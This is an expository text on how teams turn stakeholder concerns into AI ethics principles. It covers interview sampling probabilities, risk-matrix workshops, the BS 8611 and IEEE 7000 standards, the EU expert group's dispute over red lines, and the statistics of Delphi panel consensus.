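Even if researchers make themes, they can't interpret a concern that nobody voiced. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how easily that happens. If a share p of a population holds a concern, a randomly chosen person lacks it with probability 1 − p. All n interviewees lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them holds it is therefore:

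1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share who hold the concern | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 30 interviews | 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 79% | 95% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 26% | 45% |

A team that does 12 interviews has a 72% chance of reaching someone with a concern that 10% of people hold, and a 46% chance if 5% hold it. If there are ten unrelated concerns, each held by 10% of people, 12 interviews will on average reach people who hold about seven of them, and the chance of covering all ten is only about 4%.

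People who hold a concern may also not mention it, or the researcher may miss it. *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (Blair and Conrad, 2011), a study of how many interviews it takes to find faults in survey questions, adds a detection probability d, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − d·p)^n. If 10% of people hold a concern but it comes to light in only half of their interviews, the chance of hearing it in 12 interviews falls from 72% to 46%.

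Both formulas assume random, independent draws, but interview teams rarely recruit that way. Guest and colleagues criticise probability-based estimates of saturation partly for this reason. The error can go in either direction. A team that seeks out wheelchair users will hear about access problems far more often than the formulas predict, while one that recruits friends of friends may learn little more from 12 people than from three.

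Purposive sampling can, in theory, greatly reduce the number of interviews needed. In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated populations with different numbers of codes. With 101 codes, most of them rare, random selection generally took more than 1,000 interviews to find every one. About 46 were enough if each interview added at least one new code, and about 20 if the researcher always picked the most informative person next. But researchers then need some idea of who has something new to say, which is hardest to know for concerns they have never considered. For example, if nobody mentions disability in twelve interviews, that is only weak evidence that a system causes disabled people no problems.

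A concern that only one person raises is easy to lose in the analysis. Braun and Clarke do not regard a single instance as a theme, because a theme is a pattern across interviews. Van Rijnsoever advises looking critically at codes that appear only once, but notes that they may simply be rare. One credible account of a serious harm should still be enough to justify a candidate principle, which later stages can reject.

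### Polite answers and the researcher's power

Interviewees sometimes say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and most people want to sound responsible about ethics. At CSIRO, Sanderson and colleagues had three interviewers with different backgrounds question each person to reduce the influence of any one interviewer's views, and this may have worked. But interviewees who never think about the government's ethics principles would probably find that hard to admit to three people who had just sent them those principles.

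Roberts and Zarrin told interviewees that there were no right answers and used the same script for everyone. A shared script makes answers easier to compare, but it also puts any slanted question to every interviewee. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that a leaning towards value-based ethics may have influenced the scenarios. Interviewers can discourage polite answers by asking what someone did last time instead of what they believe. Even then, they get only that person's account. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that they did not observe anyone developing or using the systems.

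After an interview, the researchers decide which remarks to code, what counts as a theme and whom to quote. A second coder can catch an unusual interpretation, but two coders with the same training may overlook the same things. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), the researchers asked participants to confirm their interpretations, a practice called member checking, and let them withdraw or redact anything they had said. The researchers also disclosed that they had benefited from the kinds of data practices they were criticising.

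In member checking, the team would show the night nurse the codes it assigned to her interview answers and ask whether they match what she meant. Her response would not establish which principle the team should draw from those codes.

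## How does a risk assessment workshop turn concerns into principles?

A risk assessment workshop brings together people with different stakes in the same AI system, so they can dispute each other's accounts, which they can't do in individual interviews. The participants propose safeguards, and the research team then looks for the general rules behind them.

### A session from start to finish

Suppose a home-care agency wants an AI system to rank each day's visits by urgency, so that carers see the clients in most need first. The ranking relies largely on what clients report about their health by phone. The agency invites six staff and two clients to assess the system.

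The organisers begin by describing the system in plain language, including which data it uses and who can overrule it. Participants then list everyone the ranking could affect. They quickly name clients, carers and the coordinators who plan the routes, but may take longer to mention a client's daughter who misses work whenever a carer is late.

Next, the group names hazards and harms. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a ranking that depends on phone reports. A harm is what happens to someone as a result. For example, a man without a phone sends no reports, so he drops to the bottom of the ranking and spends the morning unable to get out of bed. The first list of hazards can come from the participants, a published standard or an AI model.

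Participants then score each harm for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. The grid of possible results is called a risk matrix. In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% and a 5 means one above 90%. Severity runs from mild inconvenience to a death or losses of more than $10 million.

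The group discusses safeguards, usually starting with the highest-scoring risks. For the man without a phone, it might ask carers to file reports on his behalf. For a woman with dementia who always says she is fine, it might let a carer's observations count as much as her own report. A client who speaks little English might need an interpreter. Each safeguard gives the person another way to be noticed when the usual one fails. The team could restate these safeguards as a candidate principle that nobody should get less care because they cannot supply information in the form the system expects.

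Deciding how general to make that sentence takes judgement. "The system should be fair" would add nothing to what a literature review had already found, while "Carers must file reports for clients without phones" is a requirement for one agency. Safeguards can recur just because they are easy to suggest. "A person should check the result" fits almost any hazard, so the organisers need to ask who would check, when, and what that person could do about a mistake.

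### Who attends changes the ranking

Two problems on the agency's list are that the system overlooks clients without phones and that it misjudges travel times, which makes carers late. All eight participants give the first problem a severity of 4, but the staff put its likelihood at 2 and the clients at 4. Everyone agrees on the travel-time error.

| Problem | Who scores it | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
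|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks clients without phones | Six staff | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Overlooks clients without phones | Two clients | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Overlooks clients without phones | All eight, averaged | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Misjudges travel times | All eight | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The pooled scores put the travel-time error first, by 12 to 10. The clients' own scores put it second, by 16 to 12.

If clients make up a share c of the group, the average likelihood is 2(1 − c) + 4c = 2 + 2c. Multiplying by the severity of 4 gives a score of 8 + 8c, which is higher than 12 only if clients make up more than half the group. Replacing one staff member with a third client would raise the score to 11 and leave the ranking unchanged. With four clients and four staff members, the two problems would tie.

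The average also hides why people disagree. Suppose three in every hundred clients have no phone. Staff who picture a typical visit may think the problem unlikely, while a client who imagines living without a phone may think it almost certain. Both could be right, because they are answering different questions, and 2.5 is a poor answer to either. If the organisers ask for reasons before averaging the scores, the group may discover that a few people bear nearly all of the risk.

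### Why multiplying the scores is disputed

Scores from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale. On the likelihood scale described earlier, level 5 is more than 90 times as probable as level 1, but its score is only five times as high.

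The agency's ranking depends on this arbitrary spacing. If only the order of the severity levels matters, the team could just as well number them 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Overlooking clients would then score 2.5 × 8 = 20, against 12 for the travel-time error, and the ranking would flip even though no one had changed their mind. Averaging the likelihood scores also relies on arbitrary spacing. The clients' own ranking holds however the team spaces the levels, because they consider the two problems equally likely and overlooking clients more severe.

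Krisper borrows an example of two fuel leaks from earlier critics. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A military risk matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

Krisper would replace the scales with estimated quantities, expressed as ranges to show how uncertain the estimates are. The home-care agency could do this for part of its problem by counting the clients without phones and measuring how long they wait, but it would struggle to quantify a client's feeling that nobody is listening.

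*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods for companies trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities, still strongly recommends risk matrices, which are easy to use and let a company compare very different kinds of risk. The review acknowledges that the rankings can mislead and that scores depend on how finely a team describes its risks. If the agency splits "clients without phones" into people who cannot afford a phone, people who cannot hear on one and people with no signal, each problem is less likely than the original, and all three may end up near the bottom of the list.

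Organisers can limit the damage by using the scores to decide what to discuss first, but not what to leave out. They can also report staff and client scores separately.

### Harms, wrongs and rights

If risk is defined in terms of harm, even perfect estimates of likelihood and severity can miss wrongs that hurt nobody. Someone who drives recklessly and hits no one, for example, may have done wrong without causing harm. Partly for this reason, *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) defines an ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause stakeholders to fail in one or more of their ethical responsibilities towards other stakeholders.

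If the home-care agency passed its clients' health reports to an insurer without their consent, it would wrong every client immediately, even if the insurer never used the reports. The risk score would be low in that case, because the likelihood of harm would be low.

Multiplying by likelihood also allows trade-offs that rights are supposed to prevent. If every client has a right to a minimum of care, punctual visits for 97 clients do not make up for neglecting the other three. Yet a serious violation that affects few people can easily score lower than a nuisance that affects everyone.

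An agency has good reason to consider likelihood when choosing and paying for safeguards, because no service could operate if it had to rule out every chance of violating a right, and an agency with too few carers has to put somebody last. But it can still set a minimum first, such as one visit a day whatever the ranking, and then use scores to compare the remaining risks.

Douglas and colleagues also distinguish between the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. At the agency, managers decide and save money on travel, while clients bear most of the risk. People who are exposed but have no say depend on the decision-makers, and Douglas and colleagues count the possibility of domination as an ethical risk in itself. Inviting two clients to a workshop does little to reduce that risk if the managers can ignore what the clients say.

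### BS 8611 and a robot teddy bear

Teams can use an existing procedure from BS 8611, a British standard that guides robot designers in identifying ethical hazards and reducing the resulting risks. The first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), covers ethical risk assessment, safeguards, ways of checking them and information for users. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) replaced it with updated guidance on identifying ethical risks, and treats psychological and social hazards as ethical hazards alongside physical ones.

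The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical risk is the probability of such harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. Douglas and colleagues find this kind of definition too focused on consequences.

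In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) applied the approach to an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks to children and lets parents watch and speak through it. They listed 13 hazards, and for each one they described the risk, rated it high, medium or low, and proposed a safeguard. A child might play with the bear obsessively, so they suggested exploring a function that makes it "need to sleep". Parents might come to rely on the bear as a childminder. Winfield and Winkle rated that risk high and proposed removing the childminding function, so an assessment can lead a team to drop a feature instead of adding a warning.

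The ratings are crude, since batteries that might catch fire and bears that might end up in landfill both get a medium. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as placing too much trust in a robot, and that designers should not rely on their own judgement of psychological risks. They recommend involving users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. Their own example had no such users, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Five of the hazards in the example, including weak security and robots that nobody can repair, were missing from the standard's list.

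### IEEE 7000 and the order of questions

IEEE 7000, a standard for system design (IEEE, 2021), starts from values instead of hazards. International standards bodies adopted it as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). It has five processes, in which an organisation explores how and where people will use the system, identifies and ranks ethical values, turns them into requirements, designs the system to deal with risks to those values, and keeps its choices open to inspection.

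The standard does not prescribe what is ethical, and it includes a warning that following it cannot guarantee an ethical system. It works better for systems with a known use, such as a care robot for a nursing home, than for general-purpose products such as a camera or chip.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how the values are found. (Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.) The project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each based on a tradition in moral philosophy:

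- Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run?
- Which personal maxims or values does it affect that the team considers important enough to preserve in society?

These questions produce a lot of material. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote.

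Spiekermann and Winkler advise against showing participants an existing list of principles first. They describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which had not seen the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, found that helpfulness, such as being able to summon staff quickly, mattered most. The comparison is only suggestive, because talking to customers may have made more difference than not having read the list.

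Starting without a list of published principles is still a sensible precaution, and a literature review remains useful later in the process. In Spiekermann and Winkler's account, the team first collects what stakeholders say about a value such as privacy, then fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Workshop organisers could likewise ask for concerns in the morning and show participants the published principles after lunch.

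Under IEEE 7000, executives and stakeholder representatives also rank the most important values rather than trade them off against each other. They consider whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means and whether existing ethical guidelines apply. Privacy might therefore rank above helpfulness even if customers ranked it lower. The team then records requirements, such as consent information that a layperson can understand, in a document called a value register.

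Both standards end with safeguards or requirements for a particular system. A team that wants principles also has to ask which reasons recur across those safeguards or requirements.

### Stories alongside risk models

In *Ethical Risk Assessment of AI in Practice Methodology*, Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues (2025) combined two methods, CORAS and the Story Dialog Method, in work with public and private organisations in Norway. CORAS comes from security analysis, and participants use it to model how a threat could exploit a weakness and damage something they value. In the Story Dialog Method, people tell stories from their own experience and examine them together. People with no technical vocabulary probably find it easier to join the discussion through a story than through a diagram.

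The team concluded that ethical risk assessment of AI is feasible in practice and drew lessons about working across sectors, flexibility and power relationships. A hospital and a bank may need different questions, but the more each adapts the method, the harder it is to compare their results. An employee may also hesitate to criticise a system her manager has just bought, whether she is asked to tell a story or give a score.

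The claim of feasibility comes from the people developing the method, and it does not show that the combination finds more risks than an ordinary discussion would. The same project has since produced ENACT, a three-step method that *Ethical risk assessment of AI in practice* (Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) presents as a qualitative assessment. The Research Council of Norway lists a training programme and a course among the project's planned results.

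Other organisers report that discussion broadens people's views. After a Swiss workshop on AI in health, participants said they had considered aspects they would otherwise have missed, according to *Translating Ethical Principles to Practical Risk Management in Health-oriented AI-systems*, a blog post from ZHAW, a university in Zurich. This is plausible, but workshop hosts are more likely to publish praise than complaints.

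### Thirty people and thirteen police uses of AI

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in the UK that did not score likelihood and severity separately. Of the 30 participants, 15 were from the police, 11 were community representatives and four were academics. About half belonged to minority ethnic communities. The organisers recruited mainly through the Police Race Action Plan, a programme to reduce racial disparities affecting Black people, and asked participants to assess the risks with racial bias in mind.

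Participants worked in six groups in the morning and six different ones in the afternoon, so that nobody sat with the same person twice. The organisers tried to balance police and community representatives and to put an academic in each group, but there were only four academics. For each use of AI, participants received a sheet describing a real example, its goals and its known risks. Each group could rate the use green (low risk), amber (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). The worksheet also had space for reasons, permitted uses, checks and monitoring.

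The groups completed 76 worksheets, and the published results contain 57 ratings.

| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting officers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Finding misconduct in body-worn camera footage* | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dashboards that check for bias | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying and summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
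| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Analysing community sentiment in public data | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarising community feedback | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Virtual assistant for the public | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing and translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |

*One more group chose a rating between green and amber.

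Jorgensen and colleagues report that participants rejected only three uses outright. The researchers scored green as 1, amber as 3 and red as 5, and counted a use as rejected if its average was above 3. This again treats an ordinal scale as numeric, and that choice affects the result. The median would have put only two uses above amber, because three of the five groups that rated victim prediction chose amber. Predicting who will reoffend was the only use marked red by every group that rated it.

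The written reasons are more informative than the colours. The group that chose green for transcription and translation was thinking about data security, training and compliance with existing rules. The group that chose red feared that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, with worse consequences for Black people. The ratings average exactly 3, or medium risk, which hides both the disagreement and the concerns that someone drafting principles would need to know about.

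The reasons also show whether participants objected to a purpose or to the way police might pursue it. Participants accepted the idea of mapping crime hotspots, but criticised the use of arrest data and the aim of making more arrests. They objected to any prediction of reoffending, and suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. They would allow facial recognition against serious crime on certain conditions, including checks for bias in the watchlist. Later, in March 2026, Essex Police paused its use of the technology after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

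Jorgensen and colleagues argue that focusing on racial bias did not narrow the discussion. Groups asked whether each tool would work, whether it would bring real benefits and whether everyone would share in them. But there was no comparison workshop without this focus, so it is hard to tell whether the focus deepened the discussion or these participants would have asked the same questions anyway.

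The researchers acknowledge other limits. Every group considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier verdicts may have affected later ratings. Nobody recorded the conversations, which helped people speak freely but left the researchers with only worksheets and their own memories. Community representatives needed encouragement at first to share their views because they felt they lacked technical expertise, while police officers with similar knowledge of AI seemed to need less. Everyone appeared confident by the end of the day, but only seven people completed the anonymous survey afterwards, and one of them pointed out that young people were missing.

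Jorgensen and colleagues did not draft principles, but their worksheets contain good material for writing one. Groups were more willing to accept tools that inform officers than tools that might displace their judgement. They wanted officers to remain accountable, and they worried about proposals that called for a "human in the loop" without explaining how this would work. A team could restate these concerns as the principle that officers should make the decision themselves, with enough time and information to disagree with the system.

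Some of the people most affected might reject even that candidate, and they were not at the workshop. Jorgensen and colleagues note that the communities most harmed by policing include people who consider working with the police the wrong strategy and may want to oppose these tools instead of assessing them.

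## What does expert review add, and how much can a small panel show?

The home-care workshop led to a candidate principle that nobody should get less care because they cannot supply information in the form the system accepts. The six staff and two clients may not know whether equality law already requires this, whether another agency has tried it and failed, or whether an engineer could build a ranking that follows it. Outside experts can tell them, and can also notice that two candidate principles overlap or that another is unworkable.

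### Comments, committees and Delphi studies

The quickest way to get expert review is to ask for comments. An agency emails its draft to a lawyer, an engineer and a professor of nursing, or posts it online, and reads the replies. This catches obvious mistakes, but the agency alone decides what to do with each comment, and it can't tell whether the people who didn't reply agreed with the draft or were too busy to respond.

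An appointed committee has more power than an expert review panel. Its members meet, argue and approve a text together. They know whom each represents, so they can bargain, and a member can threaten to leave.

In a Delphi study, experts rate statements separately and anonymously. They then see a summary of the panel's answers and rate the statements again. The organisers usually report the share of the panel that agreed with each statement, which makes the result look like a measurement.

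### The EU's committee of 52

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and, later, policy recommendations. The group drew on Floridi and Cowls's framework. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission selected 52 members through an open call. They came from universities, companies, trade unions, and consumer and civil rights organisations, and 44% were women.

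The group published the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) in December, and the draft drew more than 500 comments in about six weeks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an American digital rights organisation, praised the draft for being based on rights and for recognising that values need different treatment in different domains.

These comments had visible effects, unlike those in the three government consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied. Commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Commenters also found the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, so the group extended it to all AI applications in Europe, wherever their makers are based. The group also explained publicly how it had dealt with the main criticisms. But some commenters thought the draft too pessimistic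 about AI and others too optimistic, and the group's members were divided in the same way.

Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, writes that most groups drafting AI ethics principles ask for views before they start writing, if they ask at all, and leave little room for changes afterwards. The EU's expert group sought feedback even after publication, testing its checklist for developers through 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum.

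### The dispute over red lines

Critics objected most to the membership. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and three from lobby groups, against four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) adds that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. According to internal documents it cites, the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

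The sharpest conflict was over red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Thomas Metzinger, one of the four ethicists, drew up a list with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry members threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document, and that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. The final guidelines instead describe several such uses as "critical concerns".

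Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in slides from March that year. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he was more generous, describing them as a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* supports his harsher remarks and warns that the group may have kept the idea of trustworthy AI vague to suit industry.

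DigitalEurope's director, who represented the technology industry, defended the group as very diverse, and a Commission spokesperson said that its work went beyond ethics. Two academics with links to Google funding, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, denied that these links had affected their advice. Smuha argues that the group needed companies because they would have to apply the guidelines. The group also adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and published a dissent, but none did.

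Smuha adds that the members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points. Klöver and Fanta report one case that supports this. A passage on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, was reduced to a footnote after the academics Floridi and Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw.

The consensus rule only partly answers the charge, because it stops a faction from forcing a sentence into the text but helps a faction block one by threatening to leave. The lack of written dissents is also weak evidence of agreement, since the guidelines state on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with every statement.

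The group kept a substitute for red lines. The final text treats some rights as absolute and says that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. This is weaker than a red line such as a ban on scoring citizens, because it leaves more to judgment, and developers can usually persuade themselves that a trade-off is acceptable.

Disputes over membership matter because such texts can become law. Stix reports that the group's seven requirements formed the basis of the Commission's early plans for regulating high-risk AI. EUobserver reports that the regulation the Commission proposed in 2021 kept five of them. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups have made a similar complaint about a later EU code for general-purpose AI, alleging that large technology companies had structural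 advantages in its drafting.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for forecasting, where experts judge outcomes that nobody can check yet. The panelists' anonymity keeps a chair or a famous professor from dominating, and panelists gain little by threatening to leave.

The home-care agency could send its candidate principle to ten experts and ask them to rate their agreement with it from 1 to 5. Suppose six choose 4 or 5. Another chooses 2 and explains that "less care" is ambiguous, because a client who reports by letter might get the same visit three days late. The agency then sends each expert the spread of ratings, that expert's own rating and the comments, without names. It might also change the wording to "less or later care". The experts then rate the statement again and may keep their original rating.

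The agency should decide in advance when to stop and what counts as agreement. Interviewers may stop at saturation, but Delphi teams usually plan a fixed number of rounds or stop once the ratings settle. The consensus threshold, the share of the panel that must agree, is set by convention. Many teams choose 80%, some 70% and others two-thirds.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many recommendations pass. In *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026), 27 people rated 63 recommendations on using data from patients' questionnaires and wearable devices. Under the study's 80% rule, 55 passed and eight failed. Seven of those eight would have passed under a 70% rule.

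### Fourteen experts on autonomous medical AI

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), Nichol, Youssef and colleagues asked how seven established principles of research ethics, such as informed consent and fair selection of participants, should apply to trials of AI that works without a specialist's oversight. Their example was a system that examines eye images from young people with diabetes and immediately reports signs of diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness.

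The researchers looked for panellists in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and ranked them by experience and publications within each field they wanted to cover. They invited 24 people, and 14 joined, all based in the United States. The panel included three specialists in bioethics, three in ophthalmology and two in patient advocacy. Searching for papers is a sensible way to find bioethicists, but it is unlikely to find people such as a mother who can't get an appointment after her son's recent positive result.

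Twelve of the 14 panellists answered the first survey, which asked open questions about the example. The researchers chose statements from the answers, especially ones that showed a tension between principles, and ten panellists rated them in the second survey. Thirteen took part in the final virtual meeting, some asynchronously.

| Result | Rule | Statements | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
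| Strong agreement | At least 80% agree | 9 | Patients need clearer ways to contribute to the evaluation of clinical AI |
| Moderate agreement | 60% to 80% agree | 2 | A new ethical framework should do more to anticipate an AI tool's later effects |
| Divisive | Evenly split, with at most one neutral rating | 4 | Evaluating clinical AI is much like evaluating any other clinical intervention |

The statements that divided the panel are among the most useful results. The panel strongly agreed that a key problem is knowing whether an AI tool will work at other sites and for other populations, but split over whether this makes AI different from other interventions. In the meeting, the panellists agreed that AI differs in some ways, but still disagreed about how much and whether research ethics needs to change as a result. This dispute is narrower than the ratings had suggested.

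Nichol and colleagues drew the study's nine recommendations from the discussion at the meeting. These differ from the nine statements that passed the 80% rule, so the 80% figure directly supports only the statements. One recommendation is that trials should consider whether AI could shift costs to patients, clinics or poorly funded health systems, although the panel had split over whether to break down cost-effectiveness by population. The meeting resembled a committee more than a survey, since panellists revised statements together.

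The study did not directly address environmental sustainability, probably because its questions started from seven principles written for medical research in general. Literature reviews also tend to find that sustainability is among the least mentioned principles.

### Agreement on limits but not on reasons

*Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study on AI in the work of hospital chaplains and others who help patients with religious or existential questions. Of 149 people invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second, which contained 213 items. Most of the panel were chaplains or theologians, and nearly all lived in North America or Europe. The study did not cover patients' views. An item reached strong agreement only if at least 80% agreed and the ratings were close together.

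The panel agreed more on limits than on the reasons for them. While 86.8% agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, only 70.8% agreed that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate, and those ratings were too spread out to count as consensus. The gap was much wider for moral decisions: 96.3% supported a limit on AI's role in them, but only 40.8% agreed that these decisions should rest with religious authorities.

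Winiger and colleagues call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, which may be useful to a hospital that needs a policy by next month. But the lack of agreed reasons matters when a new case comes up. If a dying patient asks for an AI system to read a prayer because no chaplain is on duty, someone who considers the prayer invalid and someone who only worries about losing human contact may give different answers.

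### What eight votes out of ten can show

With ten raters and an 80% rule, a statement passes if at least eight agree. If a share p of all the relevant experts would agree with it, and the team picks ten of them at random, the chance that it passes is the sum of the chances of getting exactly eight, nine or ten supporters:

45 × p^8 × (1 − p)^2 + 10 × p^9 × (1 − p) + p^10

There are 45 ways to choose the two experts who don't agree, and 10 ways to choose the one who doesn't. For p = 0.6, the three terms are about 12.1%, 4.0% and 0.6%, so a statement that only 60% of experts support passes about 17% of the time. With 27 raters, as in Seringa and colleagues' final round, a statement needs 22 votes to pass.

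| Support among all relevant experts | Chance of passing with 10 raters | Chance of passing with 27 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | under 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 2% |
| 70% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% |

If a team put 20 statements to ten raters and each statement had 60% support among experts, the team would expect about three to pass. If each statement had 80% support, the team would expect about six to fail. A larger panel is much better at rejecting statements with moderate support, but no panel size makes the result reliable for a statement whose true support is close to the threshold.

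The same problem appears when estimating the true share from a result. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that share and works fairly well for small samples. For eight out of ten, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the result is compatible with both an even split among experts and near-unanimity. Even ten out of ten gives a range of 72% to 100%. With 80 raters, close to the number who rated each item in the chaplaincy study, a result of 64 out of 80 gives a range of about 70% to 87%.

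All these figures assume random selection, but none of these panels was chosen randomly. Nichol and colleagues ranked candidates by their publications and experience, and Winiger and colleagues recruited through professional networks and referrals. The intervals therefore account only for chance variation in sampling, not for bias in who was invited or who accepted. It is also unclear what population the panels would represent, since nobody keeps a register of experts on the ethics of autonomous AI trials.

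Under an 80% rule, at least three of ten raters must also withhold agreement to block a statement. Even if both patient advocates on Nichol and colleagues' panel had rejected a statement, it could still have reached strong agreement.

### Four panels on the same question

The most direct way to test a panel is to run another one on the same question. In *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) ran four at once on the meaning of "continuous quality improvement", a management term used in health care, so their study tests the method but not its use on ethical questions. They randomly assigned 119 experts to two small and two large panels, balancing the numbers of researchers and practitioners. Each panel rated how important 11 features were to the definition, discussed the results anonymously online and then rated the features again. A feature counted as important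 if more than two-thirds of the panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

The four panels agreed on only five of the 11 features, accepting three and rejecting two. The kappa for all four was 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa between the two large panels was 0.38, and between the two small panels, which each had ten raters by the end, it was 0.24.

An 80% rule would not have brought the small panels closer together. It would have kept seven features from one panel's final ratings and four from the other's. All ten raters in one panel considered the eleventh feature important, but only six in the other did, so anyone who saw only the first panel's ratings would have concluded that support for it was unanimous.

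These panels came from a single pool of experts, answered identical questions and used the same software. Two ethics teams that recruited separately and wrote their own statements would probably differ more.

Other researchers have studied how large a panel needs to be by resampling, using a computer to draw many artificial panels from one set of answers. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* resampled surveys of 175, 333 and 553 people to see how often smaller groups reproduced the full group's typical ratings. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, created larger panels from the answers of 23 experts and noted that nobody had clearly established how many participants are enough. Resampling can show how much results vary by chance, but it can't add an opinion that none of the original participants held.

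### Who drops out

Delphi studies take months, and participants drop out. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes a Delphi study run to settle a reporting standard for such studies. The standard's developers invited 934 experts, of whom 91 completed the first round, 69 the second and 56 the third, so only 6% of those invited finished. On average, participants in the later rounds had run clearly more Delphi studies than those in the first, so the panel shifted towards people already committed to the method.

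If people who dislike the draft drop out, agreement rises without anyone changing their mind. Winiger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the first-round answers of the 83 people who returned with those of the 19 who did not. They found no significant difference on any of the ten rated questions. With only 19 people in one group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but every team could still make this check.

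Seringa and colleagues could not track how each participant's answers changed between rounds because their survey was fully anonymous. They had 23 participants in the first round and recruited four more before the second. Giving each participant a code number, as Winiger and colleagues did, would have hidden names from other panellists and still let the researchers follow changes.

### Persuasion or pressure

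Anonymity protects panellists from the influence of each other's status, but they can still see from the feedback when they are in the minority. In Khodyakov and colleagues' study, ratings moved closer to the panel's median in 36 of 43 comparisons after feedback and discussion, although nobody had asked the participants to reach consensus.

In the first round of the chaplaincy study, 53.9% agreed that AI might one day be able to take over some spiritual care tasks. Panellists then saw their own answers, the panel's overall results and a selection of comments. In the second round, 80% agreed, which just met the threshold for strong agreement. Slightly more than half of those who answered in both rounds had changed their rating.

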